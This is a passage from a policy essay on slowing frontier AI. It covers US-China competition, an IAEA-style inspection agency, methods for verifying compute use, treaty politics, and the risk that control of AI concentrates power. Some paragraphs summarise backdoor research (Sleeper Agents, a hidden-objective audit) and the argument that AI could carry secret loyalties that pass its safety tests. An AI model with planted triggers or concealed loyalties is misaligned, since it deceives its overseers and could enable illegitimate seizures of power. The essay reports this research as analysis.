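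These six months are much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei acknowledges that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". On current estimates, American companies could gain three to nine months by themselves, but only by using up their whole lead. The rest of Amodei's year or two would have to come from a larger lead or slower AI development in China.

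### Would the rival's speed stay the same?

A rival that copies the leader may slow down when the leader does. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, an American pause would soon leave Chinese developers without better models to copy. A developer that could only copy would catch up with a paused leader but not overtake it.

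China's developers can do more than copy. A Bloomberg analyst quoted by Mint attributes their progress to growing expertise and to skill at fitting models to Chinese hardware. An American slowdown would probably slow them somewhat but not stop them.

A slowdown could also help the rival if researchers who want to work at the frontier left American companies for Chinese ones. Qian doubts that enough of them would go to matter. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. This evidence is reassuring about normal times, but American companies offered the most exciting work throughout those years, and a long pause would change that.

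Chips are a tighter constraint on China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These figures are based on where chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If American developers bought fewer chips, Chinese companies could not simply buy the chips left over while export controls held. Qian adds that China's abundant electricity cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

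The assumption of constant speed is least reliable under recursive self-improvement. If AI research speeds up sharply once models reach a certain level, a leader that pauses just below that level may let its rival reach it first. The rival might then make several months' progress in one month, and the leader could not easily catch up by ending its pause. But the leader also has the most to learn by pausing there, since it would be the first to face any dangers beyond that level.

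### How much lead is enough?

The laboratories that want to slow down still want democracies to stay ahead of China. In its essay on scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would thus widen the lead by restricting China's access to them, and use part of that lead for safety. It also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

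Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly proposes extending the American lead to give the country more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. The administration could reply that a country should not give up its lead for safety benefits that nobody can yet measure, especially when Chinese models might catch up within months. The laboratories' best answer is that a lead does little good if the country loses control of its own models.

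When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US should get before slowing down, none had a clear answer. Some wanted to extend the lead through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow. The government could avoid postponing the slowdown indefinitely by setting a threshold in advance. For instance, it might require slower development whenever independent estimates put the lead above six months. Companies would dispute the estimates, but those disputes would eventually end.

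Many safety measures would reduce the American lead over China very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States can adopt them and stay ahead, since it has about ten times as much computing power as China. That argument is persuasive for tests and reports, but it does not cover a long pause, which would give Chinese developers time to make up for their smaller supply of chips.

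### What smaller democracies can do

A country that builds few frontier models cannot slow frontier development much by restraining its own developers. If Britain alone banned large training runs, companies would train their models in America. Smaller democracies have more influence over what those companies need from them.

The European Union controls access to its market. Companies often follow its rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Raustiala (2024), in *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World*, writes that Bradford's later book treats Europe as a serious rival to American digital power.

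The Brussels effect is strongest where companies cannot easily separate their European business from the rest. A European rule about training data, like a Californian one, could change a model for customers everywhere. It is much easier for companies to release a model in some places and not others. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new image-processing model from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty, while releasing it elsewhere. Strict European rules could therefore leave Europeans with older models without slowing the frontier much.

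Refusing to host data centres would achieve less. Only about 18% of AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity is doubling every nine months. If the total grew at the same rate, losing all of that 18% would set the industry back less than three months, and many of the chips would move to another country.

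The Netherlands has the strongest leverage because ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to license exports of these machines to China. In principle, it could also block sales to the factories that make chips for American companies. Those factories could keep using their existing machines, so new capacity would shrink slowly, though faster if ASML also stopped maintaining the machines.

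But ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. A Dutch government acting alone to cut off America's chip suppliers could expect severe retaliation. Its position would be stronger if Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply optics, chemicals and memory chips, joined it in asking for a specific commitment, such as inspections of large training runs.

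## What could an international agency do?

A government can slow its own AI developers only while its lead lasts. Rival governments could slow theirs for longer by acting together, but each would want proof that the others were complying. Most proposals for supplying that proof start from the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had already expressed support for a similar body for AI when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty, appeared.

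### How the nuclear agency works

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, stresses that the statute requires the agency both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Poorer countries therefore had something to gain by joining.

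Inspection begins with paperwork. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, where it keeps them and how each plant works. Inspectors compare the records with what they find by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved anything. For each plant the inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

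The answer is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg without inspectors being able to prove it from the accounts, so they also depend on the seals and cameras.

IAEA inspectors who find a breach report it to the director general, who informs a board of 35 governments. The board can demand a remedy, and it reports the breach to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its assistance, but only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The agency has about 2,500 staff for all its work and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year.

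The main promise not to build nuclear weapons comes from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while all other members promise never to acquire any and must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. Before the treaty, the agency's inspectors mostly saw what governments had received with its help or had agreed to show them. An AI agency without a similar treaty would have the same limited access, and no limit on AI development to check compliance against.

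### South Africa, Iraq and North Korea

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, inspectors worked through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, compared them with the remaining uranium, and visited the shafts dug for a nuclear test. They found no sign that the government had kept anything back. The government wanted to convince them, which helped greatly.

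Iraq had also joined the treaty, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. They checked the fuel Iraq had declared, while Iraqi engineers worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider powers. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but each country chooses whether to sign it.

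In North Korea the inspectors did detect the breach. Samples they took in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

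An AI agency that checked only declared data centres would repeat the mistake nuclear inspectors made in Iraq, and even one that detected every violation would achieve little if no government were willing to act.

### Four kinds of agency

An inspectorate is one of several possible models for an international agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four bodies: an expert commission, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to give more countries access to AI, and a joint safety research project. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, identifies seven models, including one for emergency response. The table compares the four models most relevant to the pace of development.

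| Model | Function | Power | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Checks that states and companies keep to agreed limits | Can enter sites and report breaches | IAEA | Needs a treaty to enforce and governments willing to punish |
| Scientific panel | Assesses the evidence on capabilities and risks | Can only inform and persuade | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Cannot order anything |
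| Certification of national regulators | Judges whether each country supervises its own companies properly | Members can refuse trade with uncertified countries | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | May miss a breach by one company in a certified country |
| Shared laboratory | Carries out research for its members | Controls its own projects | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Outside companies can carry on |

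In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries whose regulators met its standards. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries the chips to build it. Aviation offers some evidence that this can work. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart fell short of the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. The pressure came from the value of access to the American market, since ICAO itself could not impose such a penalty. The AI proposal covers only civilian uses, so it would not restrict military laboratories.

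CERN costs roughly $1.5 billion a year, which is less than the four largest investors in AI plan to spend each day. A laboratory with a similar budget could do valuable safety research, but it could not set the pace of AI development unless governments also restrained the companies. Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models.

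### Chips in exchange for inspections

Belfield combines several of these models. National regulators would first require notice of the largest training runs, then risk assessments and independent tests. An International AI Agency would turn the national rules into common standards and check compliance, eventually by sending inspectors into data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint project with private companies.

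Countries would join the agency to get access to chips. Belfield argues that they could not stockpile enough chips to stay at the frontier, because each generation is soon out of date. He also says that each of the products that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could stop democracies from undercutting one another's rules, but its members would still fear being overtaken by China. Offering chips in exchange for inspections is also less persuasive when a country can get chips without being inspected. The US government partly weakened this incentive when it approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

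*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead gives China a central role. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt the advance of general AI until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which would appoint the head of a technical body and could overrule that body. They estimate that a pause by these two countries alone would probably gain only a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, so they want nearly every country to join.

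The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models but not train them much further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

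The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would gradually undermine any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues admit that the draft would give up America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence between governments and adding restrictions in stages.

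### What inspectors would count

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared data centres. Inspectors would get a register of the chips, updated every 90 days, and two weeks' notice before anybody moved them. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors saw them destroyed. The limit is deliberately low. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to complete 10²² operations and about two years to complete 10²⁴.

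Counting chips shows how much work a data centre could do, but inspectors would also have to find out what work it did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions. Did the developer train and use its models as it claims? Did those models meet the rules? Did the declared data centres do any undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres?

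A simple version of the third check resembles nuclear accounting:

unexplained computing = capacity × time in use − declared work

It has the same difficulty with errors. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can complete about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If inspectors could account for that work only to within 5%, the unexplained part could be 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the amount that Scher and colleagues want to ban. Baker and colleagues take on the easier task of overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the same rate, 3,000 H100s would complete nearly 10²⁵ operations in three months, so methods designed for projects of that size might miss a run that broke the draft treaty.

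Inspectors would also need to distinguish training from other work. In training, thousands of chips typically work in step and constantly exchange data, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand. Ansari cites software that used such signals to identify training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If the software were equally accurate on other work, and 10 out of 1,000 large jobs were secret training runs, it would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Nobody had systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers, because developers now train models partly by having them produce enormous numbers of answers, which looks much like customer use.

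Another method is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the inspector chooses random stretches to run again on trusted chips. If a fraction *f* of the stretches are false and the inspector repeats *k* of them, then

chance of finding a false one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the inspector can always recognise a false stretch, but Baker and colleagues note that a developer might be able to fake results that pass the check.

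Companies will not want foreign inspectors to take away their models or code. Baker and colleagues suggest testing the models on a separate set of computers. The inspectors would supply and secure these computers so that they could trust the results. The country under inspection would control everything that left the room, and would let out little more than a pass or fail.

### What could start soon?

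Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. The table sets out what each needs and how ready it is.

| Method | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Protected contact with inspectors, perhaps with rewards | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Access to engineers and an agreed list of subjects | Usable with little preparation |
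| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Already in use for other agreements |
| Taps on data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and other signals | Possibly one sensor for each chip | Needs research; could be fitted to existing chips |
| Security features inside chips | Designs that resist tampering by their owner | Needs research; insecure chips may have to be replaced |

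They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical methods until substantial research, testing and construction have been done. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. On Ansari's figures, controls inside chips are unlikely to be common before the early 2030s. An agreement signed in the next few years would have to rely on inspectors, sensors and people willing to talk.

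Insiders could be quite effective at exposing secret projects while AI development needs large teams. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of exposing a secret project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26%. A government could also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these teams, so recursive self-improvement would weaken the checks that are available soonest.

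Barnett describes a cruder method that already works, in which governments switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A complete shutdown is much easier to check than a limit on training, but it would stop everybody from using the models on those chips. He also doubts that states would open military data centres to inspectors, and a country that expected a ban might hide chips beforehand.

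### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks. It banned all American and Soviet land-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched.

Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. American inspectors stayed in Votkinsk, where the Soviets assembled a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Part of that missile closely resembled part of a banned missile, so the Americans measured vehicles leaving the plant and could X-ray some of the missile containers. Soviet inspectors did similar work in Magna, Utah, at a rocket-motor plant owned by Hercules, a private company. Both countries accepted this monitoring for 13 years. Each side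 could demand inspections at short notice, and the host had nine hours to take the inspectors from the airport to the site they named.

Belfield notes that the Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory had long held up arms control, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. The talks on these missiles began in 1981 and succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. But once Moscow had accepted inspections, American officials withdrew a proposal for access to almost any site, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants.

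The treaty shows that a government can let a rival's inspectors into a private factory without revealing everything inside. It is weaker evidence that a government would do so for its most valuable technology, because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

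### Is AI like uranium?

Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its bombs, but a government that renounced a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Belfield replies that an agency should concentrate on training, which he compares to enriching uranium because both need expensive equipment and a lot of energy. This is a good answer for future models, but it does nothing about existing ones.

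An AI inspectorate would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips as algorithms improved. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, has changed little since the IAEA began work.

Advanced chips have far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium. Hospitals, banks and weather forecasters can use the same chips that train a frontier model. Inspectors therefore cannot treat a large stock of chips as suspicious in itself, and a ban on the chips would deprive society of much more than a ban on weapons-grade uranium does.

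Private ownership does not rule out international inspection. The IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial chemical factories. But companies may oppose inspections to protect trade secrets. Belfield writes that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason.

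The greatest difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons and let the strongest powers keep theirs, whereas an agreement to slow frontier AI would have to restrain the countries in the lead. In this respect it would be closer to the 1987 missile treaty, in which the two strongest powers limited themselves and verified each other's compliance.

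Those powers also agreed that nuclear weapons were extremely dangerous, because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Governments do not yet agree on how dangerous advanced AI is. Belfield expects independent tests of new models to supply the missing evidence, and a scientific panel could help rival governments accept the same findings.

### Talks in 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all governments. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company or limit training, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

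The panel published its first brief on 21 September, about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel called the incident an early warning of one way humans could lose control, and said that today's safeguards might fail once AI systems could understand and plan around them. The brief came out two months after the attack, whereas the IPCC's main assessments take several years. But the panel could not make OpenAI change anything.

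Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Unlike the panel and the dialogue, the council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto any measure against themselves. The council could therefore support an agreement between those two countries but not force one on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei calls the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

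Direct talks between Washington and Beijing matter more. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

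The incident channel could help even without any limit on development. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, American officials could use it to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

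### What joining would ask of a democracy

A president can negotiate a treaty, but the United States can join only if two thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, so a treaty would need 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. It would also need a president willing to ratify it, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

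The United States can join some international agreements more easily than by ratifying a treaty. In 1972 Congress approved a temporary limit on nuclear missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make some agreements alone, though the next president can abandon them just as easily. Even a treaty may not last, since Trump took the United States out of the 1987 missile treaty without asking the Senate. China would have to consider whether later presidents would keep an American promise to show restraint, and the United States would worry that Chinese leaders might secretly break their promises.

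Senators often attach conditions to treaties. When they approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, they attached 28 conditions, including one that forbids inspectors to send samples from American sites to foreign laboratories. A law passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It also requires a warrant if a company does not consent, because the American constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches. Congress could adopt similar protections for data centres. But if China claimed the same national security exemption, it could keep inspectors out of the sites that Americans most wanted to see.

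The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, which the organisation's executive council can block only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded one. The draft by Scher and colleagues also includes challenge inspections but requires its own council to approve them, and the draft's general rule is that such decisions need consensus. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

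Legislators would also have to decide how much power to delegate. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limit on training at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Acting this quickly would help the agency keep up with AI, but American courts might not treat such a decision as law. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions the ozone treaty's members made after the United States joined were not automatically enforceable in American courts. Congress would therefore need to approve each new AI limit or authorise an American agency to adopt it.

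The American government would at least have a veto on the council, but Britain, Germany and Japan would not unless the United States and China agreed to admit them. Their parliaments would be asked to accept limits that two foreign governments could change, and would have good reason to demand a vote on the council before opening their data centres to inspection.

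## Would the power to direct AI endanger the democracy that holds it?

Licences, chip controls and inspections would give officials power they now lack. A state strong enough to control AI could also use it, and some people fear that such a state would no longer have to answer to voters, courts or rival branches of government.

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued that liberty survives only where the state and society are about equally strong. If the state is too weak (an "absent Leviathan"), it cannot keep order or protect anybody's rights, and if it is too strong (a "despotic Leviathan"), people cannot resist it. In the corridor between these extremes, the state and society both grow more capable while each restrains the other.

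In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

Mass surveillance used to require huge numbers of willing staff. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants. An AI system could watch every street camera continuously at much lower cost. Bullock and colleagues also worry about "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offence. Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators had Tesla recall the software in 2022, though they could hardly enforce the stop-sign rule as strictly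 on human drivers.

AI could also weaken the state by helping people and companies hide money or create false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than officials could follow. A government that could no longer tax or police its citizens would lose authority even if it remained democratic.

Nobody can measure the corridor, so the argument cannot show whether a particular law gives the state too much power. The danger depends heavily on whom the law gives the state power over. An agency that licenses a dozen companies learns very little about ordinary citizens, but the danger grows if better algorithms lead officials to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, or to restrict what researchers may study and publish.

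### Seizing power with fewer people

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. It lasted about six hours. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would pass its safety tests and reveal that loyalty only after an army had adopted the system. A small group with temporary sole use of the best AI could plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than its opponents.

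Researchers have shown that models can hide planted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. This is a good reason to give inspectors the same access. The coup argument is more speculative, because it assumes AI that can run armies and ministries with hardly any human help.

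A single national AI project would make it more likely that one group has sole use of the best AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. One project could guard its weights more closely than several companies could, and it would have no domestic rival pushing it to cut precautions. But it could also give one president and a few managers control of the most capable AI in the country. If several organisations had comparable models, the others might detect or resist an abuse by one of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their best systems with more than one institution.

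Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 raises a mild form of this problem, because the government may get access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. That is harmless while a month's lead gives little advantage, but it would be less harmless if AI research sped up sharply.

### Companies that nobody elected

Leaving AI to private firms carries the opposite danger. Amodei writes that companies, such as the East India Company, have sometimes taken on the role of a state. By 1803 the East India Company had nearly 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not take over its rule of India until 1858.

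A government that relied on one developer's models for defence and tax collection could find that company hard to control, and voters could not remove its chief executive as they can a president. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely hold this power alone, and he wants companies to divide their own power. Anthropic, for instance, has an independent trust meant to hold it to its mission.

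OpenAI's experience with such arrangements is discouraging. Its non-profit board fired Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had more power over the company than the board did, and they would lose much of that power if AI could do their jobs.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much leverage the American government has over an AI company. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.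 In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

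Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of the wider ban.

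The Pentagon applied the label under two procurement laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the label under one law | The label under the other law |
| First ruling | 26 March: temporarily blocked the measures | 8 April: left the label in force |
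| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for criticising it | The law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's risk assessment had wrongly assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models inside military systems. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports Lin's view that the company could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding. But her rulings did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and her March order left it free to switch to another supplier (Lin, 2026).

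The Washington court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it refused authorised military tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Lin also called AI models black boxes, but pointed out that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Unpredictability therefore hardly explains why the Pentagon singled out one company. The Washington judges said they did not disagree with her conclusions, since they were interpreting a different law.

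Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

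Despite its leverage, the government did not get what it had asked for, and it also depended on Anthropic. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran a month after Trump's order. A smaller supplier with fewer other customers might well have given in.

The Pentagon also had a democratic argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says that a company embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Amodei to decide how the military fights, but a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else without trying to cut off the supplier's other business.

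Citizens would also be safer if surveillance limits were set by law, so that contract negotiations could not remove them. Amodei proposes to stop agencies from buying bulk data about Americans from private brokers and to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

The dispute was about military use and had no direct effect on the pace of AI development, but it shows a risk of licensing. The government pressed Anthropic to remove safety limits, whereas supporters of licensing usually imagine a government that makes companies more careful. An official with broad power to refuse licences could have held up Anthropic's next model until the company agreed.

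### Spreading defences instead

Some critics would avoid this danger by restricting AI less and preparing society better. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think limiting who may have powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared if the technology leaked.

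Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would place many defences where attacks arrive. A model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but an email service can check the sender and the links. Like many people who want AI development to slow, they also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

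Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He would speed up technologies such as vaccines, indoor air filters and more secure software, which protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on keeping the defences decentralised.

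Some harms may come too fast for such defences. If an engineered virus had infected 100 people and the number doubled every three days, it would have infected about 100 million after 60 days. Covid vaccines took most of a year to develop. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology.

Even an existing defence may be adopted too late. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to disrupt at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring, is a disadvantage when hospitals are slow to adopt defences and attackers can act without anyone's approval.

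Air filters would work against a virus nobody had seen before, but installing them in most buildings would take years. Slower AI development could provide that time, so resilience and restraint partly complement each other.

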